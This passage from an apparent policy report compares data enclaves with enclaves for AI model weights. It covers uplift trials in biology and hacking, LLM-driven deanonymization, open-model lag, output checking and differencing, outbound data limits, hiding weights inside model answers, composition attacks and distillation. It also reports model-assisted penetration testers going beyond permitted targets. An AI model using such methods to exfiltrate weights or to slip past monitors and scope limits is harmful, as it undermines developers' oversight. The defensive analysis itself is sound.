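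OpenAI ran the closest experiment to what a thief might do, using its own model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues removed its refusals and trained it to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI was already selling, and o3 was below the level at which the company's policy calls for extra safeguards. Removing the refusals was the easy part, but the model's abilities still limited how dangerous it could be. That is reassuring about gpt-oss-120b, but a thief with a frontier model would start with much greater abilities.

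In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Anthropic described their overall hacking abilities as the strongest of any model it had released. To the extent that the two forms differ only in filters outside the weights, someone who stole the weights could run either form.

### What novices and experts achieve in biology

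Once the refusals are gone, the harm depends on how much the model helps a user do something dangerous. Researchers measure this in controlled trials, where they give some participants a model and the others only the internet, then compare the results. Most of this work concerns biology, because developers and governments worry that a model could help someone produce a dangerous virus.

AI models appear to help a lot with written and computer-based biology tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial with 57 people who had no background in biology. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, and 47 with some programming experience did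 longer computer-based tasks. Those who used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who did not (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The advantage nearly disappeared in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone, four hours a day, on tasks that modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and makes cells glow. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial is more relevant to a thief than one with ordinary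 chatbots would be.

Four people with the models finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help with some steps. For example, 68.8% of the people who had them managed to grow human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

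This is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people in either group finished. Forecasters had expected 27% of people with the models to succeed and 12% of those without them. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The models' own mistakes explain some of the failures. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them in the lab. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 people with the models requested the correct pieces but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that clumsy lab work was the main problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts with researchers from RAND. Many people had requested the right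 pieces along with wrong ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

Skill with lab equipment may be a weaker barrier than it sounds. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic lab skills. Hong and colleagues' results fit that argument, since more than half the people without a model learned to grow human cells. But if most novices can learn a skill from videos, a stolen model can't make many more of them succeed at it.

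Someone who already has a biology degree may be a more worrying user, since they need less help from the model. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhDs. The protocols the biologists wrote averaged 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol without a critical mistake. No published trial seems to have tested experts using models in a laboratory.

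Trials of written plans have shown more uplift as models have improved. In 2024 a trial with 100 participants found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). In its later trials Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Claude used it without safeguards. Participants with Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and participants with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The laboratory trial shows that someone with a better plan is still far from having a weapon.

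### What hackers achieve with a model

Hacking is done on a computer, so a thief needs no lab skills to benefit from the model. The best recent trial of hacking found much larger effects than the laboratory trial in biology did.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a trial of penetration testing, in which an organisation pays people to break into its own network and report the weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to receive Claude Code running V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The others could use any tool except a language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network, and experts awarded 1 to 8 points for each weakness a participant proved.

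| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of proven weaknesses | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Went beyond the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The success rate for reaching the internal network rose from 15% to 65% with the model. Reaching that network is the best proxy for serious harm, because organisations usually keep their valuable data there.

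Human skill still mattered. The highest score, 158, went to someone without a model. When Yu and colleagues ran the model by itself on the same network, it scored 76, more than the average person in either group, but never got inside. It kept attacking one website, whereas people told their models to give up and try another. This favours a thief who knows something about hacking over one who knows nothing, but the trial doesn't show how a complete beginner would have done.

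Of the 13 people who got inside with the model's help, 12 used the same weak point in the network. If models tend to attack in similar ways, defenders with access to the same model could find and fix those weaknesses first. A stolen model that its developer has not yet released would be more dangerous in this respect, because most defenders couldn't run it.

Participants with the model made 505 attempts on targets outside those permitted, while the other participants made 8. Such attempts would be a serious problem for a company that hires testers, but they matter less for theft because a criminal isn't restricted to permitted targets.

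### Measuring the uplift from a theft

None of these trials measures marginal uplift, because the comparison groups had no model instead of a public one. Suppose a stolen model got 70% of attackers into the internal network in Yu and colleagues' trial. The uplift would be 55 percentage points over people with no model, but only 5 points over people with V4.1-Flash. The *u* in the weights formula is the 5-point difference.

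A better design would give one group the new model and the other the best model they could download. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview came close to this by also comparing it with the company's own older models. Participants made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview seems to have helped, but a difference of one or two mistakes may be due to chance, since it would be odd if biologists really did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5.

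The trials could also understate the danger. They tested models that companies had already released or were about to assess for release, with participants who had fixed hours and no intention of hurting anyone. A group with stolen weights could practise for months, fine-tune the model for a single purpose and run many copies at once. The participants also made a harmless virus or broke into a practice network, so researchers have to guess how far success at those tasks predicts success in a real attack. Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, makes the same criticism of biosecurity tests in general in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

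Testing the real harm would be unethical, and no outsider can test a stolen model that nobody admits to having. The results therefore support the fairly modest claim that uplift from recent models is already large for some computer work and small or uncertain for lab work.

### Identifying people one at a time

A thief with de-identified records has different work to do. The thief can match the records to names in bulk, but someone then has to check the doubtful matches and find a way to profit from each person in turn.

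The matching also often fails. In a test for the US health department around 2010, researchers tried to match about 15,000 patient records, stripped of the identifiers that US privacy rules require hospitals to remove, to a commercial database of names and addresses. They correctly identified two people, or 0.013%. Records in an enclave keep more detail, so the rate for a leaked enclave file would probably be higher.

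One objection to this evidence is that it predates AI agents, which can do the checking and searching for very little money. Recent experiments support this objection. In January 2026, the computer scientist Tianshi Li showed that public models with web search could link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific pieces of their published research, although Anthropic had removed the names before releasing the transcripts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and a different group of colleagues tried to identify the people behind anonymous online accounts. Their best method identified 68% of the people, and 90% of its guesses were correct. The best method without a language model identified almost nobody.

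Their agent cost a few dollars per person. At $3 each, investigating everyone in a file of 500,000 people would cost $1.5 million. A human investigator who took two hours per person would need a million hours, or nearly 600 years of full-time work. A blackmailer could skip most of the file and have the agent investigate the 5,000 most promising people for $15,000. At 90% accuracy, about one in ten of the people the agent named would be the wrong person and might get a threatening letter about someone else's illness.

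Public models were good enough in both experiments, so an attacker wouldn't need a stolen one. The experiments don't show how well the method works on microdata, because both used free text in which people mentioned jobs, projects and opinions that an agent can search for on the web. Microdata is mostly codes and numbers. A search engine won't find the Kirkwall vet from her income and diagnosis, though her occupation and place of birth might be enough in such a small town.

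No published experiment seems to have had AI agents attack a realistic enclave file, although UK Biobank's oversight committee asked for roughly that study. Until someone runs one, the free-text results are the best evidence about files that contain a lot of writing, such as doctors' notes, but they are weak evidence about tables of coded answers.

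## Measurements of how long a leak stays harmful

A leak can be irreversible because nobody can recall the copies or because the copies never stop being harmful. Recorded cases suggest that leaked personal records and leaked weights are about equally hard to recall. They differ much more in how long a copy matters. A personal record can harm someone for the rest of their life, while recent measurements suggest a frontier model keeps its lead over public models for roughly two to eight months.

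### How long census offices keep records closed

Census offices wait decades before publishing old forms with names on them, and their rules show how long officials think personal information stays sensitive. The US waits 72 years, and opened the 1950 census in April 2022. The Census Bureau and the National Archives agreed on that period in 1952, and Congress wrote it into law in 1978. England and Wales wait 100 years, and opened the 1921 census in January 2022.

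Millions of Americans counted as children in the 1950 census were still alive when its forms became public, but only people over 100 could have found themselves in the British release. Neither waiting period seems to be based on a measurement of harm. Census offices also promise these periods to encourage honest answers, so they have a reason to choose longer ones than the harm alone would justify.

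British officials have treated some fields as more sensitive than others. After a freedom of information ruling, the National Archives opened the 1911 census three years early, in January 2009. Until January 2012, it withheld the column where householders had listed anyone who was deaf, blind, "lunatic", "imbecile" or "feeble-minded". Almost everyone listed there was dead by 2009, so officials may have been thinking partly of surviving relatives.

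US health privacy rules protect a patient's records until 50 years after death. If the Kirkwall vet were an American patient and lived to 85, her hospital would have to protect her diagnosis until 2106.

### Which facts about a person go stale

| Field | How it ages |
|---|---|
| Address | Out of date for perhaps half of people within ten years |
| Income and occupation | Often change within a few years |
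| Diagnosis | May matter for weeks (a broken wrist) or for life (epilepsy) |
| Date and place of birth | Never change |
| Genome | Never changes, and reveals information about relatives |

About 8% of Americans move home in a year. If everyone were equally likely to move, the share still at the same address after ten years would be 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. The real share is higher because some people move often and others hardly ever do. An outdated address can't be used to send someone a threatening letter, but it can still identify them if the intruder has a register from the same period to match it against.

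Leaked genomes stay harmful longest. A child inherits half of each parent's DNA, and a grandchild shares about a quarter with each grandparent, so a genome that leaks today gives information about people not yet born. DNA collected at crime scenes was still as useful decades later, in 2018, when Californian police used it to identify a serial killer through distant relatives who had uploaded their own DNA data to genealogy websites.

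Personal information can also become more dangerous over time. Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons, and after the invasion of 1940 the German occupiers used them to find Jews. Neither a closure period nor an estimate of harm made on the day of a leak can account for a change like that.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

For weights, the equivalent question is how long a stolen model remains more capable than the models anyone can download. Several groups measure this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

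Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

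Epoch's rule favors open models. The researchers recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

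The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer lag of about eight months for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI borrowed its method from school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The researchers chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, then converted ability to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the test, scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

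DeepSeek's own tests suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so a developer couldn't have tuned a model to those. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models lagged further on private benchmarks (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). Public tests therefore probably understate the lag.

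The lag also varies from one release to the next. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older, according to CAISI (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest measurement and uses a different public index. As of 3 December, 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score matched by the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears.

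### What a lead of a few months is worth

The 64-day figure is more useful for estimating harm. By Raschka's measure, someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have been ahead of the public for 64 days. Nobody can yet measure this period for the latest closed models, so *T*, the time until public models catch up, has to be forecast from past lags.

In the earlier fraud example, the stolen model caused 10 extra successes a year. The table applies three measured lags to that rate. Public models usually improve in steps, so the uplift shrinks before it disappears, and the last column accounts for this. If the uplift falls steadily to zero, the total harm is half as large.

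| Lag used for *T* | Length | Extra successes, constant uplift | Extra successes, shrinking uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Epoch AI, average for early 2026 | 4 months | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 6.7 | 3.3 |

How long a stolen model stays ahead of public ones depends as much on the date of the theft as on the choice of lag. If public models take four months to match a new model, someone who steals it two months after release has two months of the lead left, while someone who steals it three months before release has seven. All these measurements start from public release dates, and Epoch and Raschka warn that developers may have had better models in private, which a spy inside a developer would presumably target.

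*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes open release of dangerous models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That fairly describes the total risk, but a leak adds very little to it after *T*, when the freely downloadable model may be cheaper to run than the leaked one. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't get as far.

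The vet is 55 and may live another 30 years. Four months is about 1% of that.

### Dangerous tasks

Open-weight models could lag further behind in the abilities that matter most for misuse than a general index shows. Kimi K3, released in July, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. But when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall because the test gives credit for earlier stages.

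It did better in a simulated attack on a small company's network, finishing all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. The two best closed models finished in six and seven attempts out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so even those results may not carry over to a well-guarded company.

Across hacking tasks, the lag looks somewhat longer than on the public general indexes. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

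GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability in about half the expected time. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking when it appeared. Adding the usual lag of about six months would give it a lead of more than a year. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's researchers, goes further and treats the two models as similarly capable. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous, but Epoch's scores suggest that it isn't exaggerating by much.

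No comparable measurement seems to exist for biology. The lag there could be longer than in hacking if developers filter their open models' training data.

### Harm in the first weeks

The weights formula spreads harm evenly over the lead, but much of the harm could come at the start. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. A thief who took the weights in the first week could have looked for the same flaws before any of them were fixed.

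Attackers can move quickly once they have a capable model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built a working attack on each of six recent versions of Firefox in under two days, for about $1,000 each. Similar attempts on Chrome failed.

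Suppose a stolen model causes 20 extra successes in its first month and 2 in each later month. It would cause 26 over a four-month lead and 34 over an eight-month lead, so halving the lead from eight months to four would prevent less than a quarter of the harm. If harm is concentrated like this, a short lag is much less reassuring than it appears from the earlier table, and an enclave's protection matters most in the weeks around a model's release.

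Some victims stay vulnerable for longer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Papadatos, a critic of open release, who points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A hospital that takes a year to fix a flaw is exposed for the whole year, but for most of that time the attacker could be using a public model instead of the leaked one.

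### More hardware and more users

Cheaper computing could let more people run a stolen file as it gets older. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would grow by about 36% over a four-month lead (2^(4/9) ≈ 1.36). Even if the number of attempts *A* grew just as fast, the increase would matter less than the uncertainty in the lag.

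Once public models catch up with a leaked model, the extra people who gained access through the leak could run a public one on the same hardware, and they may not need special chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A thief with an old, very large model would probably do better to download one of these newer, smaller ones.

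### A short lead in AI research

A lead of a few months could have lasting effects if the thief uses the model to build better models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses mainly on this danger, since its primary use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research. According to the standard, a model's value at that point comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from selling access to it.

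If a stolen model makes a rival's research three times as fast for four months, the rival does 12 months' worth of work in that time. It keeps this eight-month gain after public models catch up with the stolen one. The weights formula leaves the lasting gain out because it covers only the time up to *T*.

Only states and large companies could benefit much in this way. The speed-up is also hypothetical, and experiments take computing time no matter how quickly a model generates them. But for these thieves, the lag is a poor measure of a theft's value.

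### If open releases slowed

Every estimate of *T* depends on developers continuing to publish good open models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models in December, so the lag would have been nearly twice as long without the Chinese releases.

Developers have begun to hesitate to release the weights of models that are good at hacking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. Two weeks makes little difference to a lag of six months, but a longer delay would. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it.

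A ban might reduce misuse overall, but it would make stolen weights more valuable, because there would no longer be a free model only a few months behind the stolen one. Closed developers could have a similar effect by keeping their best models private for longer, since rivals can't distil a model they can't query. Before relaxing controls on older models, an enclave's operators would therefore need to check that public models had caught up on the tasks they were worried about.

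## Tests of output checks and outbound data limits

An enclave can control what leaves it by inspecting each output or by limiting how much can leave in a given time. Data enclaves mostly inspect outputs, while the most detailed proposal for weight enclaves relies on a limit, because a model is far larger than the results most researchers need to take away. Inspection works poorly against outputs that are harmless separately but revealing together, a problem that is manageable for records but much harder for weights.

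### Why the minimum count is usually ten

The first check on a table is usually a minimum count. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the reason with a business sector with only two companies. If a table gives their combined turnover as £1 million, company A can subtract its own £400,000 and learn that its rival's turnover was £600,000. If the total covers three companies, A can't tell how much of the rest belongs to each of the other two.

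Three is therefore the lowest safe minimum, but most enclaves choose a higher one. Griffiths and colleagues found minimums from 3 to 30, and ONS uses 10. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, traces the ONS figure to 2003, when the ONS research laboratory chose it partly because of a simulation, since lost, and partly because researchers would tolerate it. Ritchie finds no comparable statistical argument for any number above three, and thinks most enclaves use 10 because other enclaves do.

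Enclaves also have different rules on zeros. The Department for Education normally allows them, while UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* rejects any count below 10, including zero. If a table shows that zero of the 40 pupils in a group passed an exam, anyone who knows a pupil in the group learns that pupil's result. Slides from Safe Researcher Training (2025) call this class disclosure, and list it, low counts and differencing as the things to check in any table of counts.

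### Finding one person by subtraction

Differencing means subtracting one published result from another to reveal a smaller group. Ritchie gives an example with two tables, one of all residents and one of homeowners. These are the rural columns, with the difference added:

| Age | Rural residents | Rural homeowners | Difference: rural non-homeowners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 55–59 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
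| 60–64 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 65+ | 14 | 11 | 3 |

Every published count is above 10, so both tables would pass the ONS minimum. But anyone who has both can see that exactly one rural resident aged 50 to 54 doesn't own a home.

Neighbours may already know who that is. The harm comes when the tables also contain something confidential. Suppose they give average incomes of £30,000 for the 12 residents and £29,000 for the 11 homeowners. The totals are £360,000 and £319,000, so the one resident who isn't a homeowner earns £41,000.

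Some attempts to hide small counts make them easier to recover by subtraction. The Department for Education's rule about recalculating totals protects counts only within a single table. In another of Ritchie's examples, a researcher hides a count of 4 in one table and reduces the total from 40 to 36. A second table of the same people still gives the total as 40, so a reader can recover the missing 4. With a minimum of 3, the researcher would have published the 4. A higher minimum can therefore expose more of the counts it was meant to hide.

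Ritchie tested this by generating random datasets, making pairs of tables from them and counting how often subtracting one table from the other exposed a group of one or two people. With 500 people in the dataset, no such group was exposed in 5% of runs with a minimum of 3, and in 33% of runs with a minimum of 10. With 5,000 people, no such group was exposed in 65% of runs under either minimum. Random data probably exaggerate the danger, since the same test on three real datasets exposed no groups of one or two.

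Percentages did worse on real data. If a table lists 92% of 12 residents as white, one resident is not white. In the two smaller real datasets, 13% and 60% of the counts implied this way were 1 or 2. A busy checker who sees only the total of 12 could easily miss the implied count of 1.

No rule can completely prevent differencing, which is subtracting one table from another to isolate one person. Ritchie points out that for any table, there is some other table that would make this possible. To rule it out, a checker would need to know every table that anyone has made or will make from the same data. Most research enclaves accept some risk of differencing in return for useful results.

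### Two checkers and half an hour

OpenSAFELY, a service for analysing English health records, assigns two people to check every request. Each has passed an exam in output checking, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). They mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and no file leaves until both approve it. Most checks take less than 30 minutes, and most requests come back within a week.

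A second checker helps most when the two checkers make different mistakes. In a hypothetical case where each independently misses 10% of problems, both would miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent for differencing, because two people checking the same table will miss the same problem if both have forgotten a similar table from last year.

There seems to be no published estimate of how many problems checkers miss. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) recommends two checkers and suggests that enclaves count the outputs one checker missed and the other caught. It also reports little agreement on what enclaves should measure. The case for human review therefore rests more on experience and public trust than on tests.

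Software can take over some routine checks, but *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) notes that earlier rule-based tools also could not deal with differencing. The toolkit it describes, SACRO, runs checks as researchers produce their results and leaves the decision to a person.

Checking becomes much harder when the output is a trained model. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) gives the example of a support vector machine, a common type of model whose file must contain copies of some of its training records. A researcher could therefore export patients' data without realising it. The paper also warns that most checkers at the time had little or no familiarity with such models. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification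 models* (2025) cites a study of British enclaves that still found too little understanding and too few tools.

Automated attacks on a model are a useful test, but a good average result can hide serious danger to a few people. Suppose a test tries to guess whether each of 1,000 people was in the training data. It is right about 20 unusual patients every time and does no better than a coin toss for the other 980. Its overall score of 51% (490 + 20 out of 1,000) looks harmless, but those 20 patients have no protection. For this reason, the software package described in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) also estimates the worst case. According to Green and colleagues, specialists agree about which models are definitely safe or definitely unsafe, but most models are likely to fall into a large area of "it depends".

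### What a checker would look for in work on weights

These tools look for personal data in a model. A weight enclave needs to look for the model itself, or for dangerous knowledge, in whatever a researcher wants to export. How feasible that is depends on the type of output.

| Output | What a checker would look for | Could a person do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Dangerous instructions and clues to the model's design | Partly, by reading it |
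| Activations | Detail that would help someone copy the model | Hardly, because they are long lists of numbers |
| Gradients | The same, plus traces of the training examples | Hardly |
| Fine-tuned copies | Nothing, because the copy is a working model | No inspection needed if the enclave bans them |

Text is the easiest output to inspect. A checker can see that an answer explains how to attack a power station, though recognising a dangerous step in biology might take an expert. Text has no obvious equivalent of the minimum count used for personal records, because ten similar answers are no safer than one and may be more dangerous.

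Activations quickly become too large to inspect. For example, a model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer for each token generates 2 megabytes of activations per token (100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes), or 2 gigabytes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. But few auditors need to take this data out of the enclave. The auditor who trains a classifier to detect pandering could do the whole analysis inside and export only a single percentage.

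Gradients are the values of ∂*L*/∂*w* that fine-tuning uses to adjust the weights. There is one for every weight, so a full set is about as large as the model. Gradients can also reveal training data. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images from gradients alone. A developer might need to send gradients between data centres, but an outside researcher would rarely have a good reason to export them.

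A fine-tuned copy of the model should never leave the enclave, because it contains nearly everything the original does and the fine-tuning may have removed its refusals. Output checkers need no skill to apply this rule, whereas they do need skill to judge whether a small medical model has memorised a patient's data.

### Half a day for the records, three years for the model

Size gives a weight enclave an advantage that a data enclave lacks. If an enclave allows *r* gigabytes to leave each day, a file of *S* gigabytes takes

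*t* = *S* / *r*

days to get out. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a 1-terabyte model takes 1,000 days, or nearly three years. But 1 gigabyte is also a million records of 1 kilobyte each. The file on 500,000 people would be gone in 12 hours.

A lower limit would not protect the records. To make stealing that file take 1,000 days, the enclave would have to allow only 500 kilobytes out a day, which is less than the file size of many academic papers. Even then, a thief could take 500 people's records every day, and the harm to each person would not depend on whether the thief got any more records.

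A partial copy of a model is worth much less than a proportional share of the full model's value. After 500 days, the thief has half the weights, but they will probably produce nonsense because a model passes its calculations through all its layers in order. A skilled thief might repair a model with a few small gaps by training it further, so the copy's value rises very late in the transfer but before the last byte arrives.

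The limit also doesn't have to hold forever. If public models catch up after *T* days, a thief who finishes later than that has gained very little, so it is enough to keep

*r* < *S* / *T*

For a 1-terabyte model, the limit could be as high as 8.3 gigabytes a day if the lead is four months (about 120 days), or about 4.2 gigabytes a day if it is eight months. If the model spends months inside the developer's network before release, *T* has to include those months too. This kind of limit does not work for a genome or a date of birth.

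Some data enclaves limit the volume of exports, as UK Biobank planned to in April. Green and colleagues say that the effectiveness of such limits "is not known". Judging by the arithmetic, a limit can discourage someone from exporting a whole database by accident or out of laziness, but it can't protect any particular person in it.

### The outbound limit in the SL5 standard

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026, makes an outbound limit the last line of defence for model weights. Hardware at the boundary of the weight enclave would enforce a fixed maximum rate for outgoing data. The standard also calls for monitoring, including searches for data hidden in ordinary messages. Even if an intruder controlled the servers and avoided every alarm, the limit would make the weights leave too slowly to be useful.

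This depends on the models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", an assumption the draft standard states openly. If they aren't, the developer needs some other control. The draft tells developers to base the limit on the model's size and the threat they face, and lists the exact thresholds as an open question.

The draft also suggests ways to work within a low limit. Developers could put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. They could combine results before sending them out, or remove "thinking tokens", the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. A powerful model could send out only the plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside could carry it out.

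Data too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it very difficult to train one model across several sites, because the sites need to exchange gradients constantly. According to the standard, one speculative solution is to exchange gradients daily on physical drives, but training across distant sites may not be feasible under its rules.

### Where a limit falls short

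The assumption that a model's outputs are much smaller than its weights fails for a popular commercial service. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's models were generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, so less than two days of ordinary answers would equal the size of a 1-terabyte model. Any limit high enough to allow those answers would also let the model out, unless the company divided the traffic among many enclaves with separate limits.

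The assumption is much safer for outside research. If 20 auditors each took out 5 megabytes of notes and results a day, the total would be 100 megabytes, a tenth of the 1-gigabyte limit. The SL5 network is also meant for development and internal use, with no internet connection. A limit therefore suits an enclave for auditors better than the commercial use that funds the model.

A model's size still protects it less than the calculation *S*/*T* suggests, because compression research shows that a model's useful content can take up less space than its file. A cautious developer would set the outbound data limit well below *S*/*T*.

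At least one test of output checks has been encouraging. An intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's normal answers. Roy Rinberg and colleagues (2025) designed a defence that checks whether the model would really have given each answer, allowing for harmless rounding differences. On an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, it cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5%, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%. That would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200, so one that would otherwise take two days would take over a year.

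This works because an answer with hidden content differs from an ordinary one. It detects hidden content much better than a person reading the text does, though nobody seems to have published a test of it on a deployed frontier model.

The limit also covers only data sent over the network. The SL5 standard allows encrypted drives for large transfers, and a drive that holds a whole model fits in a pocket, so the security of those drives depends on the people who carry them and the locks around them. A limit based on the size of a large model would not protect a small one, because an attacker could copy out a 7-gigabyte model in a week at 1 gigabyte a day.

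The standard describes another gap, which resembles differencing. Hardware can check that the developer has approved each operation on the weights, but an attacker might combine approved operations to get data out. According to the standard, current chips cannot prevent these "composition attacks".

### Learning a model from its answers

In distillation, a thief trains another model, called the student, on the original model's answers. This is a deeper problem for both inspection and limits because every answer is a genuine response to a permitted question. The SL5 standard lists outputs among the assets that need protection for this reason.

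In the simplest form, someone collects a large number of questions and the original model's answers. Fine-tuning then adjusts the student's weights until it is likely to give the same answers. A student learns more from each question if it can also see the probabilities behind the answer. Suppose the original model has to complete the sentence "The vet examined the ...", and gives *dog* a probability of 60%, *cat* 30% and *horse* 9%. The finished text shows only *dog*. The probabilities also show that *cat* would have been a good answer and that *horse* was plausible. If the original model gives word *k* the probability *q*ₖ and the student gives it *p*ₖ, training reduces

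*L* = −Σ *q*ₖ log *p*ₖ

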